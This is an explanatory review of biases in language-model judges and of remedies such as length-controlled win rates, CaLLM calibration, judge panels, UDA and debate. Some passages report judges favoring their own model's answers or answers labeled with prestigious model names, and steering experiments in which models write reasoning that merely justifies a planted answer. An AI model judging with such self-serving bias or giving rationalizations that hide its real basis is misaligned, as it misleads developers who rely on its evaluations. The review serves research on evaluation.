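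Anchoring was the only bias that clearly appeared in the same direction as in humans, with an average score of 0.163, while framing appeared in the opposite direction. Kraishan contrasts thinking with a one-line instruction to repeat every number in the prompt before answering. The instruction lowered anchoring in all five scenarios, but only by 0.015, or about 9%, and the effect was not statistically significant.

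### Does reasoning defend an early answer?

One proposed explanation for a link between reasoning length and position bias is early commitment, where the reasoning only supports an answer the model had already selected. If the model selected that answer because of its position, longer reasoning would produce more arguments for it.

Cox and colleagues looked for such early answers inside five small models without reasoning training, using four yes-or-no tasks. One task asked whether a sentence about sports was plausible. They recorded the models' activations just before the reasoning began and computed the direction

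w = (average activation before "yes" answers) − (average activation before "no" answers).

On new questions, they measured how closely the activation pointed along w and used this to predict the final answer. They report AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen "yes" case gets a higher value than a randomly chosen "no" case. Random guessing would give 0.5. The AUC was above 0.9 on most tasks but only 0.69 to 0.88 on logic puzzles, where most of the models needed the written reasoning to do well.

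To test whether the direction influences the answer, they added a multiple of w to the activations while the model wrote:

new activation = old activation + αw.

This often reversed the answer, and did so more often than adding an equally large vector in an unrelated direction. The written reasoning changed to fit the new answer. In one case, a model pushed toward "yes" wrote that Lionel Messi is a basketball player. In other cases, the reasoning listed correct facts but ended with the wrong conclusion. Because the researchers kept adding w up to the last word, some of the effect may come from pushing the final answer directly.

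A model can have an answer before it reasons and still change it when the reasoning implies a different one. When Cox and colleagues replaced the reasoning with an ellipsis, the models usually kept their answers. When they replaced it with reasoning that implied the opposite answer, the models changed their answers more often, in 52% to 78% of cases on one task.

Two further details limit how far these findings apply to position bias. Cox and colleagues shuffled the options and predicted whether the answer was "yes" or "no", not which slot it was in, so the early commitment they found is to content. And in the one reasoning model they tested, GPT-OSS 20B, early answers were much harder to detect on three of the four tasks, and steering had almost no effect. The evidence for early commitment is therefore weakest for reasoning models, the kind in which Xiao Wang found the link between reasoning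 length and position bias.

Dang, Li and colleagues (2026) offer a different account for reasoning models in *The First Impression Problem*. They propose that a model forms a quick guess when it reads the question and keeps checking if its reasoning leads elsewhere. They estimated the guess by asking for direct answers, then compared reasoning traces by how close the guess was to the reasoned answer. In a character-counting task, DeepSeek-R1 used an average of 557 tokens when the guess was closer and 736 when it was further away. On a harder dataset, the averages were 2,966 and 4,214.

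They also tested two interventions meant to change the amount of checking. One removed the question from the model's context partway through the reasoning so that it could no longer prompt the first guess, and this reduced the redundant reasoning. The other planted a guess, and the amount of overthinking changed accordingly. These results support the claim that first guesses make traces longer, but they don't show that longer traces make answers more biased.

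In the counting task, R1 was right 56% of the time when it answered directly and 99% of the time after reasoning. Reasoning therefore corrected nearly all of the wrong first guesses, though it wasted some tokens, and it does not appear to have served to defend those guesses. A long trace can be a sign that the model is working to correct its first answer, although it may not always succeed.

*Does Thinking Help Fairness?* (2026) suggests how longer reasoning could either remove a position preference or strengthen it. Its researchers followed pairs of matched cases that should have received the same answer and measured the gap between the two predictions as the reasoning went on. The gap grew toward its maximum in pairs that ended in different answers and stayed near zero in pairs that ended in the same answer. Some of this pattern results from sorting the pairs by their final answers. Still,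 the researchers' interpretation is plausible. They think that reasoning makes a model more confident in whatever the evidence in its trace favors. A small preference for one slot then disappears if that evidence comes from the content, but may become a firm choice if there is little evidence.

### From multiple choice to judging

In the experiments on length, budgets and early answers described here, the models answered questions, estimated quantities or made choices of their own, and none acted as judges. The earlier comparisons of judges with and without thinking did not relate position bias to the length of individual traces.

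*Value Leakage* includes one experiment with judges, which tests the effect of labels instead of length. Betley and colleagues asked coding agents to grade a spreadsheet of answers that were labeled as coming from different models but were all written by one model. Every agent gave higher scores to answers labeled with the name of a more capable model. Claude Code also scored answers labeled Claude Opus 3 above those labeled GPT-4o, and OpenAI's Codex did the reverse on one of two datasets. Telling the agents to grade fairly removed the bias in Claude Code but not in Codex.

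A truncation test with judges would be simple to design. The researcher would save a judge's trace for each order of a pair, cut it at several fixed percentages of its length, resume it many times from each cut, and check whether the verdicts drift toward one slot. Pairs of equal quality would be especially informative because better problem solving could not explain the result.

If a judge's verdicts flip more often on pairs with long traces, developers can use trace length as a warning sign, even if difficulty causes both the long traces and the flips. They could then judge only the pairs with long traces in the other order as well, instead of paying for a second call on every pair. Judging a few hundred pairs in both orders would be enough to check whether this works for a given judge.

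## Correcting scores after the verdict: calibration from length control to CaLLM

Most of the remedies so far change how the judge reaches its verdict. Calibration instead corrects the resulting score, confidence or win rate. (The averaging over both answer orders in *Large Language Models are not Fair Evaluators* also goes by the name of calibration, but it works by calling the judge more often.)

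### Length-controlled win rates

In the benchmark AlpacaEval, GPT-4 Turbo compares a model's answers to 805 instructions with those of a fixed baseline, also GPT-4 Turbo. The win rate is the average probability that the judge prefers the model's answer. Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues (2024) showed in *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval* that a developer could easily raise it. When they told the baseline model to answer in as much detail as possible, its win rate against its own ordinary answers rose from 50% to 64%. When they told it to be concise, the win rate fell to 23%.

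They correct for this with a logistic regression that predicts the judge's preference:

P(model wins) = σ(m + c · tanh(d / s) + t), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)).

Here m stands for the model's general quality relative to the baseline and t for the difficulty of the instruction. The middle term is the effect of length, where d is the difference in length between the two answers, s is the standard deviation of such differences, and c is the strength of the effect. The tanh function levels off, so each additional paragraph has less effect. After fitting the regression, Dubois and colleagues set the length term to zero and average the predicted probabilities over all instructions.

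Suppose a model has m = −0.4, c = 1 and t = 0. If its answer is one standard deviation longer than the baseline's, the length term is tanh(1) = 0.76 and the predicted chance of winning is σ(0.36), or 59%. At three standard deviations, the chance rises only to 64%. Without the length term, the chance is σ(−0.4), or 40%, so the model seemed better than the baseline only because it wrote more.

The table gives win rates in percent, before and after length control, for prompts that asked for concise, ordinary or detailed answers.

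| Model | Concise | Ordinary | Detailed |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | 22.9 → 41.9 | 50.0 → 50.0 | 64.3 → 51.6 |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 13.7 → 23.0 | 18.3 → 23.7 | 24.6 → 23.2 |
| GPT-4 (June 2023) | 9.4 → 21.6 | 15.8 → 30.2 | 23.2 → 33.8 |
| Claude 2.1 | 9.2 → 18.2 | 15.7 → 25.3 | 24.4 → 30.3 |

The correction worked very well for the first two models but much less well for the others. Claude 2.1's range shrank only from 15 points to 12. Some of the remaining effect may be legitimate, since a terse answer can omit useful information. *Following Length Constraints in Instructions* (2024) reports a similar remaining effect, with one model's length-controlled win rate varying between 23% and 29% as the requested length changed.

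Length control also brought the ranking of models closer to Chatbot Arena's ranking, which comes from a website where people vote on pairs of anonymous answers. The rank correlation rose from 0.94 to 0.98, though with 38 models the difference could be due to chance (p = 0.07).

The regression needs no human labels because it uses only the judge's verdicts. But without such labels it can't separate padding from useful detail, so it removes the whole effect of length. Developers can exploit this, as Dubois and colleagues showed by cutting GPT-4's answers to a few characters except where they were good and about as long as the baseline's. The regression attributed the losses to the answers' short length and raised the win rate from 3.7% to 25.9%. Penalizing large values of c lowered this to 12.2%, still more than three times the original figure.

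Once the length term is removed, the prediction depends only on the model and the instruction, not on what the answer says. Length control can therefore improve a leaderboard, but it can't be used to decide which of two particular answers is better.

### Calibrated on average, biased within groups

*A CaLLM Judge is a Better Judge* corrects individual verdicts, using human preferences as the standard. A judge is calibrated if its confidence matches how often people agree with it. Among pairs where it gives the first answer a 70% chance of being preferred, people should prefer that answer 70% of the time. The following invented judge passes this test.

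| Pairs where the judge's confidence is 70% | Number | People prefer the first answer |
|---|---|---|
| First answer is longer | 100 | 55% |
| First answer is shorter | 100 | 85% |
| All | 200 | 70% |

The judge is nonetheless biased toward length, since it is 15 points too confident in longer answers and 15 points too doubtful of shorter ones. Ordinary calibration methods can't correct this. Platt scaling, for example, fits one logistic curve to all confidences, so it changes every 70% confidence to the same new number.

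CaLLM's researchers define the bias for a group g as

bias(g) = max over I of |E[Y − f(X) | X in g, f(X) in I]|,

where f(X) is the judge's confidence in the first answer, Y is 1 if people prefer that answer and 0 otherwise, and I is a band of confidence, such as 60% to 80%. In the example the bias is 0.15 for both groups. Multicalibration means keeping this error small in every group and every band at once.

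### How CaLLM works

1. The judge reads each pair once and states its confidence in the first answer as a number.
2. A language model turns each answer into an embedding, a long list of numbers that represents its content and style. The program subtracts one embedding from the other and compresses the difference to between 4 and 32 numbers.
3. An existing algorithm called MCGrad receives these numbers, the judge's confidence and the human labels. Using decision trees, it searches for regions where the confidence is too high or too low, and corrects them.
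4. For a new pair, the program applies the corrections. The verdict changes if the confidence crosses 50%.

In the example, MCGrad might find a region where the first answer is usually longer and lower the confidence there toward 55%. Developers don't have to identify length as the problem first, but if they already suspect a bias, they can add a feature for it, such as which answer is longer.

The paper proves a limit on the bias that remains in any group:

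bias(g) ≤ max over I of [ατ + P(I)(λφ + ψχ)] / P(g and I).

- ατ is the error that the algorithm still tolerates in the patterns it corrects.
- λ is the part of the judge's error that the features don't reveal, and φ is the part of group membership that they don't reveal.
- ψ is the mismatch between the group, as far as the features reveal it, and the pattern that stands in for it. χ is the visible error that the algorithm's patterns can't express, plus a small penalty.

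Because these quantities are multiplied, the features need not identify the group if they show where the judge goes wrong. If they do neither, the bias can remain in full. Suppose a judge assigns a 50% probability to the first answer in every pair, people prefer the first answer in 90% of cases in one half of the data and 10% in the other, and no feature distinguishes the halves. The judge is calibrated on average, so the algorithm finds nothing to correct, and a bias of 40 points remains. Including the group as a feature makes φ and ψ zero, which leaves only the first term.

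The limit applies only if the corrected confidences are multicalibrated for the kind of data the developer uses them on. It is also weak for rare groups, because their denominator is small.

A second result concerns accuracy, which rises by at least

E[|2f* − 1| for changed verdicts, 0 otherwise] − 2α(τ₁ + τ₂),

where f* is the corrected confidence and the last term allows for imperfect calibration. If CaLLM reverses 100 verdicts out of 1,000 and is 60% confident in each new one, 60 of them should be right, compared with 40 before. That is a gain of 20 verdicts, or 2 percentage points, minus the allowance.

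### Results on known and unknown biases

The main experiments used Muse-Glimmer-30B, an open model from Meta, as the judge. The researchers calibrated on four fifths of each dataset and tested on the rest, rotating which fifth was held out. For each group, they sorted the pairs by confidence, added up the gaps between confidence and human preference, and measured how far the running total strayed. The table gives this error in percent for the worst group. The first two bias columns show results for the raw judge, Platt scaling, CaLLM, and CaLLM with the bias groups named.

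| Dataset | Pairs | Position | Verbosity | Unspecified groups, raw → CaLLM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PKU (safety prompts) | 73,900 | 12.3 → 5.3 → 2.8 → 2.6 | 22.5 → 18.6 → 5.6 → 2.8 | 12.3 → 3.9 |
| ArenaExpl (user votes) | 53,800 | 16.1 → 5.2 → 3.7 → 2.5 | 16.2 → 9.5 → 4.5 → 2.6 | 16.1 → 3.3 |
| PPE (user votes) | 10,200 | 15.0 → 5.8 → 5.4 → 3.7 | 16.1 → 11.7 → 7.5 → 4.0 | 15.0 → 7.2 |
| RewardBench | 3,000 | 7.4 → 7.2 → 6.9 → 4.7 | 13.1 → 10.3 → 5.2 → 4.7 | 13.8 → 8.0 |
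| MT-Bench | 709 | 15.9 → 15.2 → 13.4 → 12.5 | 16.2 → 18.5 → 13.5 → 12.3 | 21.7 → 18.8 |

Much of the raw error seems to be general overconfidence rather than bias. On ArenaExpl, the raw figures for position and verbosity are almost the same, and Platt scaling, which doesn't use group information, removed two thirds of the position error. Correcting by group mattered most for length. It also reduced family bias (here, a Meta judge's treatment of answers from Meta's Llama models) from 16.1 to 2.6 on ArenaExpl, but Platt scaling alone reduced it to 3.9.

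The researchers formed the 1,000 unspecified groups by splitting the data according to embeddings of the prompt and answers. CaLLM typically halved the error without being given these groups. The groups are less independent of the method than their name suggests, because CaLLM's features come from embeddings of the same answers.

The position result on PKU fits the theory well. The features predicted the position group no better than chance, but CaLLM still cut the error to 2.8. Specifying the group barely reduced it further.

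The method needs many labels. With about 570 calibration pairs on MT-Bench, it hardly reduced the errors. The paper reports no strong evidence of miscalibration in 12 of 14 tests, but its threshold for strong evidence is a p-value of 0.00001, and the raw judge also passes the test on MT-Bench.

Accuracy rose from 63% to 69% on PKU, from 86% to 93% on RewardBench, and by 2 to 5 points elsewhere. This may be due to reduced bias, but MCGrad is trained on features of the answers and human labels, so it may instead have learned to predict what people in each dataset prefer from the answers themselves. The paper doesn't test MCGrad with the embeddings but without the judge's confidence, which would show how much the judge contributes. The raw judge's reported accuracy may also be slightly too low, since temperature scaling appears 1 to 2 points more accurate even though it can't change which answer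 is ahead.

CaLLM and length control also use different definitions of bias. If people in the calibration data prefer long answers, CaLLM will keep that preference or even strengthen it, whereas length control removes it.

### What chain of thought does to the probabilities

Calibration works best when the judge's numbers distinguish clear cases from close ones. *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution* (Wang, Zhang and Choi, 2025) tests whether a CoT prompt preserves this distinction. The researchers read the probabilities of all possible verdicts and used either the most likely verdict or the mean, which is the weighted score used in G-Eval. The judges either scored each answer separately from 1 to 9 or chose between two answers shown in both orders. The table gives accuracy on RewardBench in percent, with a tie counting as half.

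| Judge and task | CoT, most likely | CoT, mean | No CoT, most likely | No CoT, mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, scoring | 85.1 | 87.4 | 84.0 | 88.0 |
| Llama 3.1-8B, scoring | 69.6 | 72.7 | 72.2 | 79.3 |
| Mistral 7B, scoring | 60.4 | 63.8 | 62.7 | 72.1 |
| Prometheus 2 7B, scoring | 64.3 | 64.6 | 66.0 | 75.2 |
| GPT-4o, choosing | 88.4 | 88.6 | 89.7 | 90.5 |
| Llama 3.1-8B, choosing | 68.9 | 74.2 | 58.9 | 68.6 |
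| Mistral 7B, choosing | 56.3 | 63.9 | 53.8 | 59.1 |
| Prometheus 2 7B, choosing | 59.6 | 69.7 | 48.2 | 48.8 |

When the judges scored answers, removing CoT added 6.5 points on average when the mean score was used, but only 1.4 when the most likely score was used. This seems to be because CoT narrows the distribution of scores. On a scale from 0 to 1, the standard deviation of GPT-4o's scores was 0.10 without CoT and 0.04 with it.

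With x for the prompt, r for the reasoning and s for the score, the full distribution would be

p(s | x) = Σ_r p(r | x) · p(s | r, x).

Once the judge has written one explanation r, only the score probabilities given that explanation, p(s | r, x), are available. Suppose half of the explanations a judge might write lead to an 8 and half to a 6. After writing one that leads to an 8, it will give an 8 with near certainty, although the average over all explanations is 7. Sampling several explanations would recover some of the spread but take more compute, and Wang and colleagues didn't test this.

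Most of the mean's advantage comes from breaking ties. Without CoT, Llama's most likely scores tied on 35% of pairs, and the mean picked the better answer on 69% of those. Since a tie counts as half correct, breaking ties accounts for about 6.7 of the 7.1 percentage points between the two methods.

Averaging a judge's probabilities over both answer orders can also recover a preference when the verdict flips with the order. If a judge gives answer A a 95% chance when A comes first and 40% when it comes second, the verdicts conflict and a position swap records a tie, but the average is 67.5%, so A wins. For Llama with CoT and an option to declare a tie, averaging the probabilities before choosing raised accuracy from 56.7% to 73.1%. Wang and colleagues also found that CoT made severe position bias more common. Averaging recovers less in those cases, because a judge that gives the first slot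 99% in both orders shows almost no preference between the answers themselves.

Small judges still needed CoT to choose between two answers, probably because the comparison was too hard for them without it. The study used one short CoT prompt for each task and no reasoning models, so it shows little about current judges that reason at length.

### A judgment that the output format distorts

The requested format can also distort a judge's output. In one example from *Judge Circuits Explain Format-Induced Inconsistency in LLM-as-a-Judge* (Feldhus, Baeumel and colleagues, 2026), Gemma 3 12B gave two descriptions of a boy jumping into a lake a similarity score of 3 out of 5, but answered "No" when asked whether they were similar.

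The researchers traced which internal connections affected the verdict in five open models, both when the models gave a rating from 1 to 5 and when they gave a label such as "Yes" or "No". The two formats shared a set of components in the middle and later layers but used partly separate components to produce the requested words. Disabling the shared components destroyed the models' ability to judge. In every model except Gemma 3 12B, it usually harmed factual knowledge less than disabling an equally large random set of components.

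Feldhus and colleagues then copied the shared part's activations from a prompt with a five-star rating into a yes-or-no prompt that would have produced "No". If the shared part carries the judgment, the answer should become "Yes". In Qwen2.5-7B, this happened in at least 99% of cases on four of the five tasks. In the other models it usually failed, with success rates of 0% to 5% on many tasks. They attribute the failures to the components that produce the words, but acknowledge that the copied pattern may itself depend on the format in those models, which would weaken their explanation.

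The evidence for reading the judgment from the model's activations is somewhat broader. The researchers found a single direction in the activations that tracks the rating, and used it as a score without human labels. On small sets of preference data, it beat the written ratings of four of the five models. On restaurant and shop reviews with one to five stars, the probability-weighted rating was better, so the internal signal isn't always worth the extra effort. Reading it also requires access to the model's weights. Feldhus and colleagues leave open whether the same separation exists when a judge writes out its reasoning first.

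### Compared with reasoning prompts

| Method | Human labels | Cost per verdict | Must the bias be known? | What it corrects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CoT prompt | None | Often a few hundred extra tokens | No | Single verdicts |
| Length control | None | Almost nothing | Yes | Win rates and rankings of models |
| CaLLM | Thousands, to work well | One judge call and two embeddings | No, but naming it helps | Single verdicts on pairs |
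| Mean of the distribution | None | Nothing extra, if the probabilities are available | No | Single scores or verdicts |

With calibration, most of the effort goes into preparation rather than each verdict. This suits a developer who judges many similar answers with the same model. If the judge or the kind of question changes, the old corrections may be wrong, and the developer needs to check them against fresh labels. A CoT prompt is easier to reuse, but in the earlier experiments its effect on bias varied with the judge and the task.

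The two approaches also correct different errors. A reasoning judge can find a mistake in a proof that nobody has labeled, whereas a calibrator can only learn from past cases which kinds of answers deserve less confidence. A developer could in principle use both, but the only direct evidence on combining them is the comparison by Wang and colleagues, where CoT usually made the score distribution less useful. CaLLM might be less affected because its embeddings still distinguish pairs to which the judge assigns the same extreme confidence. A developer with labeled pairs can test this by running the judge on them with and without CoT and calibrating both sets of confidences.

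## Pooling judges: panels, repeated sampling and debate

A developer without enough labels to calibrate one judge can instead combine the verdicts of several. This works well against errors that differ between judges but poorly against errors they share.

### What averaging can remove

Suppose k judges score the same answer. Each judge's error has variance v, and the errors of any two judges have correlation r. The variance of their average score is then

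(1/k²) · [kv + k(k − 1)rv] = v(r + (1 − r)/k).

With v = 1, r = 0.5 and k = 5, the variance is 0.5 + 0.5/5 = 0.6. With five independent judges, it would be 0.2. The table shows the variance for other panel sizes and correlations, also with v = 1.

| Correlation | 1 judge | 3 judges | 5 judges | 9 judges | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 0.33 | 0.20 | 0.11 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 1.00 | 0.67 | 0.60 | 0.56 | 0.50 |
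| 0.9 | 1.00 | 0.93 | 0.92 | 0.91 | 0.90 |

Averaging judges' scores doesn't reduce a bias they all share. If each judge overrates an answer by b points on average, so does the panel, and its expected squared error is b² + v(r + (1 − r)/k). With b = 1, that is 1.6 for the panel of five and 2 for a single judge. Biases in opposite directions at least partly cancel. In Soumik's padding test, Llama 3.3-70B strongly favored the long version and Claude Sonnet 4 slightly favored the short one, so an average of the two would be less biased than Llama.

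A majority vote can make a shared bias worse. If nine judges each independently have a 60% chance of wrongly preferring a padded answer, the majority will prefer it 73% of the time.

Repeated runs of one judge differ only in the random choice of words, so their verdicts are usually highly correlated and pooling them helps little. In the Qwen 3 comparison, voting over repeated verdicts tripled the compute and raised the 4B judge's accuracy by less than a point.

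### A panel of three small models

In *Replacing Judges with Juries*, Verga, Hofstätter and colleagues (2024) proposed replacing a single large judge with a panel of smaller models from different companies. Their panel was Command R, Claude 3 Haiku and GPT-3.5. On three question-answering datasets, the judges saw a reference answer and voted on whether a model's answer was correct. On difficult prompts from Chatbot Arena, the judges scored each answer against a baseline, and the researchers averaged the scores. The table gives Cohen's kappa with human graders for the question-answering datasets, and the correlation with Chatbot Arena's own ranking of models for the Arena prompts.

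| Judge | Natural Questions | TriviaQA | HotpotQA | Arena ranking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 0.627 | 0.841 | 0.830 | 0.817 |
| Command R | 0.734 | 0.902 | 0.815 | 0.817 |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 0.749 | 0.894 | 0.873 | 0.883 |
| GPT-3.5 | 0.726 | 0.859 | 0.833 | 0.883 |
| Panel | 0.763 | 0.906 | 0.867 | 0.917 |

The panel beat GPT-4 in every comparison, but so did Haiku alone. The panel scored at most 0.014 higher than its best member on each question-answering dataset, and slightly lower on HotpotQA. The Arena correlations come from a ranking of only nine models, so swapping two neighboring models could erase the difference between 0.917 and 0.883.

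GPT-4's low score on Natural Questions was partly due to its prompt. Verga and colleagues suspected that it reasoned too much and brought in outside knowledge when it only had to compare an answer with the reference. Telling it not to "overthink" raised its kappa from 0.627 to 0.725, closing most of the gap to the panel, but the same instruction severely reduced GPT-3.5's performance.

The panel also reduced self-preference. On one dataset, every judge overestimated its own model's accuracy, relative to human graders, by more than any other judge did. On HotpotQA, deviations from the human scores had a standard deviation of 2.2 points for the panel and 6.1 for GPT-3.5. Averaging shrinks self-preference but doesn't eliminate it. If one of three judges adds 6 points to its own model's score and the other two are fair, the average is still 2 points too high.

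At 2024 prices, the panel cost seven to eight times less than GPT-4 Turbo because it used small models. A panel of large models would cost several times as much as a single large model.

### Nine judges and about two votes

How much a panel can help depends on r. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) measured r for nine models from seven companies, including Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-V3. For each of 1,000 items, the models decided whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it, or does neither. The correct label was the majority verdict of 100 people.

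The judges' errors had an average correlation of 0.391. Dividing v by the variance of the mean gives the number of independent judges that would be equally useful:

effective votes = k / (1 + (k − 1)r) = 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391) = 2.18.

Even an unlimited number of such judges would be worth only about 2.6 votes (1/0.391). *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?* (Li, Yu and Li, 2026) reports between 1.97 and 2.23 effective votes from 32 judges on the same kind of task.

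In the main test, Kohli's panel was right on 72.0% of items and its best member on 71.8%. On two similar datasets and on RewardBench, the best member beat the panel by 2.5 to 6.5 points. This comparison slightly understates the value of panels, because a developer needs labels to find out which judge is best. The published error rates imply that the average member was right on 67.5% of items in the main test, so the panel was 4.5 points better than a judge picked at random.

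Unanimous verdicts were wrong 9.1% of the time, whereas independent judges with the same error rates would almost never all make the same mistake. Some of the labels used to score the verdicts are debatable, since people disagreed about many items. But even on items where at least 80% of people agreed, the panel was worth only 2.67 independent votes.

Errors were only slightly less correlated between models from different companies (0.39) than between models from the same company (about 0.44). The highest correlation, 0.60, was between two models from different companies, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Li and colleagues therefore replaced up to two of the most accurate judges in panels of five or seven with less accurate ones whose errors were more distinctive. This raised the panels' accuracy by 0.1 to 1.1 points, a small gain given that the search for replacements requires human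 labels.

A CoT prompt raised the correlation between the errors of Kohli's judges to 0.456, which lowered the panel from 2.18 to 1.94 effective votes. The panel's accuracy fell from 72.0% to 69.2%. Kohli suggests that shared reasoning amplifies shared errors. The individual judges may also have become less accurate with CoT, which would lower the panel's accuracy even if the correlation had not changed.

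If the direction of a shared bias is known, the pooling rule can counteract it. *Beyond Benchmarks* (2026) describes a jury of GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 that grades proofs on a seven-point scale. When the three scores are within one point of each other, the jury uses the lowest, because LLM judges tend to be too generous. Averaging the scores would preserve that bias. However, under this rule one judge's unfounded objection is enough to lower the grade of a correct proof.

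### Agreement from surface cues and shared rubrics

Judges can also agree because they all respond to the same superficial features. In *Beyond the Illusion of Consensus*, Song, Zheng and Xu (2026) had Claude Opus 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.1 grade texts by 32 models on 100 writing tasks. With 11 temperature settings, this made 105,600 evaluations.

One task was to write an investor pitch for a Chinese education startup. The pitch projected rapid growth from after-school tutoring, even though in 2021 China had banned companies from running such tutoring for profit. Gemini scored it 9.9 out of 10 and Claude 9.3. Both praised its professional presentation and confident projections, and neither mentioned the ban.

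Song and colleagues propose a method that makes the judge recall what it knows about the subject before grading:

1. Before reading the text, the judge writes down relevant expert knowledge, including standards and common mistakes.
2. It lists features that might mislead it, such as a confident tone.
3. It turns its notes into a rubric for this particular task.
4. It scores the text on each criterion, citing evidence, and checks whether any of the listed features influenced the scores.

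Like the planning judges described earlier, this judge sets its criteria without seeing the answer. For a Gothic horror story, criteria such as "Restraint in Revelation" replaced "Suspense" and "Style". When the notes included the tutoring ban, Claude lowered the pitch's score to 6.5 and GPT-5.1 gave it 3.7, but Gemini still gave it 9.9.

The method made the judges agree less. The average correlation between two judges' scores fell from 0.64 to 0.43 for texts by DeepSeek-R1, and from 0.67 to 0.53 for texts by Qwen3-235B. Song and colleagues take this as evidence that the earlier agreement rested on surface cues. They also report that agreement rose in education and academic writing, where experts share standards, and fell slightly in literature. These results by domain are hard to reconcile with the overall drop, since the largest fall they report for any domain is 0.06.

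A second test varied how much of the rubric the judges shared. When each judge wrote its own rubric, the average correlation was 0.24. When all of them used the same five headings, such as "Content" and "Structure", but wrote their own criteria under each, it rose to 0.62. The paper attributes 62% of the agreement to the rubric's structure because the increase of 0.38 is 62% of the higher correlation.

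But judges with different rubrics are partly measuring different things, so they should agree less even if they all judge well. Two teachers who mark the same essay, one for grammar and one for argument, will often give different grades. The test therefore shows that high correlation between judges can depend on a common rubric, but not that the common rubric made their scores worse.

The study had no human grades, so we don't know whether the knowledge-based rubrics made the scores more accurate, but the pitch is a convincing example of an error they can prevent. Grading with these rubrics takes three to four times as many tokens as ordinary grading, or about 1.3 times as many if the developer saves each rubric and reuses it for many answers to the same task.

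### Learning a correction from other judges

UDA (Unsupervised Debiasing Alignment) uses agreement between judges as a substitute for human labels. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *UDA*, had ten models answer 500 prompts and judge one another's answers in pairs. Each judge's verdicts produce a separate set of Elo ratings, a system from chess in which a model gains points when it wins:

new rating = old rating + K(s − p).

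Here p is the chance of winning predicted by the current ratings, s is 1 for a win and 0 for a loss, and K sets how much one comparison counts. K is ordinarily fixed, in this case at 32. UDA trains a small neural network to choose both K and s for each comparison, and s can then be any number between 0 and 1. The network takes as input embeddings of the two answers and of the judge's own answer to the same prompt. These embeddings can show that an answer closely resembles the judge's own.

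Suppose two models have equal ratings, so that p = 0.5, and a judge prefers the answer that resembles its own. The usual rule adds 32 × 0.5 = 16 points to the winner's rating. If the network sets K = 16 and s = 0.6, the winner gains only 1.6 points.

Training pulls each judge's ratings toward the average of all ten judges' ordinary ratings. Zhang and colleagues then applied the network, without retraining it, to 100 new prompts that had human ratings.

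| Method | Spread of ratings between judges | Correlation with human ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary Elo, one judge at a time | 194 | 0.65 |
| UDA, one judge at a time | 71 | 0.81 |
| UDA without the judge's own answer | 66 | 0.51 |
| Average of the ten judges' ordinary ratings | – | 0.89 |

UDA made individual judges much better on average, but simply averaging the ten judges' verdicts worked even better. A developer who already has all ten verdicts therefore doesn't need UDA. It could be useful to someone who trains it once and can afford to run only one judge afterwards.

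The version without the judge's own answer produced the closest agreement between judges but matched human judgments worst, even worse than ordinary Elo. Zhang and colleagues call this a false consensus. They also acknowledge that UDA may reinforce a bias that most judges share, such as a preference for long answers.

The paper leaves unclear how much UDA relies on the judge's verdicts. In the printed algorithm, the network does not receive the verdict as input, and the network's s replaces the verdict in the rating formula. The judge would then affect the result only through its own answer to the prompt, which could explain why weak judges became almost as good as strong ones. But the paper elsewhere describes the network as correcting the verdicts, so the algorithm may be missing a step.

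### Debate and a final aggregator

In a debate, judges read each other's arguments before the final verdict. Ma and colleagues tested a design with two roles. A judge scores both answers and gives its reasons. A critic, encouraged by its prompt to disagree, criticizes that judgment and gives its own. The judge then revises or keeps its scores, and its scores after three rounds determine the verdict. This takes seven model calls, compared with one for an ordinary judge.

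They compared this with an aggregator, a model that reads independent judgments by several models and either selects one or writes its own.

Both designs were scored, as in CALM, by how often the verdict stayed the same after a change to the prompt. The table averages the results for GPT-4o-mini, Llama 3.3-70B and DeepSeek-V3 over two datasets. In the debates, each model was its own critic. The aggregators read four judgments and wrote their own verdicts.

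| Change | Single judge | After three rounds of debate | Aggregator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Swap the answers | 80.9% | 69.2% | 83.5% |
| Lengthen one answer | 74.4% | 66.3% | 74.6% |
| Claim that most people prefer one answer | 74.6% | 70.6% | 73.5% |
| Tell the judge to reason independently first | 85.3% | 73.3% | 84.0% |

Debate lowered consistency on all four tests. Consistency fell in the first round for every combination of judge and critic, and later rounds did not reverse the drop.

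Ma and colleagues conclude that debate amplifies bias, but a simpler explanation is that it makes verdicts less stable in general. A critic that looks for reasons to disagree could well have that effect, and they don't report how often two debates over the same unchanged prompt end in different verdicts. The last row also isn't a measure of bias in the usual sense, since a judge that changes its verdict after reasoning may have corrected a mistake.

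The aggregators improved noticeably only on answer order, where GPT-4o-mini's consistency on one dataset rose from 79.3% to 85.4%. This is plausible because the four judges may favor different positions. But long answers and claimed majorities probably push most judges the same way, and the aggregator also saw the altered prompt. According to the paper's introduction, aggregators that write their own verdicts substantially reduce bias, but over all the settings tested, aggregators were slightly less consistent than single judges.

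The choice of critic mattered in debate. Ma and colleagues also used a critic modified internally so that the order of the answers couldn't affect it. After three rounds with this critic, GPT-4o-mini was consistent on 83.1% of swapped MT-Bench pairs, compared with 79.3% without debate and 64.8% when debating itself. Llama 3.3 gained less than a point on MT-Bench and lost 3.5 points on the other dataset. Adding the modified model to an aggregator's pool made little difference.

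### Reasoning and pipelines in math grading

*Rethinking LLM Judges*, presented at the machine learning conference ICLR in 2026, directly compares reasoning prompts with methods that use several model calls. Five models graded solutions to competition problems, and the researchers compared the models' scores with human grades on two benchmarks, Putnam-AXIOM-Grading and IMO-GradingBench.

Unstructured CoT often made the judges' scores less consistent and did not significantly change their agreement with human graders. A CoT prompt that prescribed a structure for the reasoning restored the lost consistency and often improved on judging without CoT. The benefit was largest for reasoning models such as DeepSeek-R1, which already reason at length and so may gain more from being told what to check than from being told to reason more.

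The more elaborate methods, including debate, G-Eval and chain-of-verification, did consistently worse than simpler ones. G-Eval adds generated evaluation steps to the prompt. In chain-of-verification, a model drafts an answer, writes questions that test it, answers them and revises the draft.

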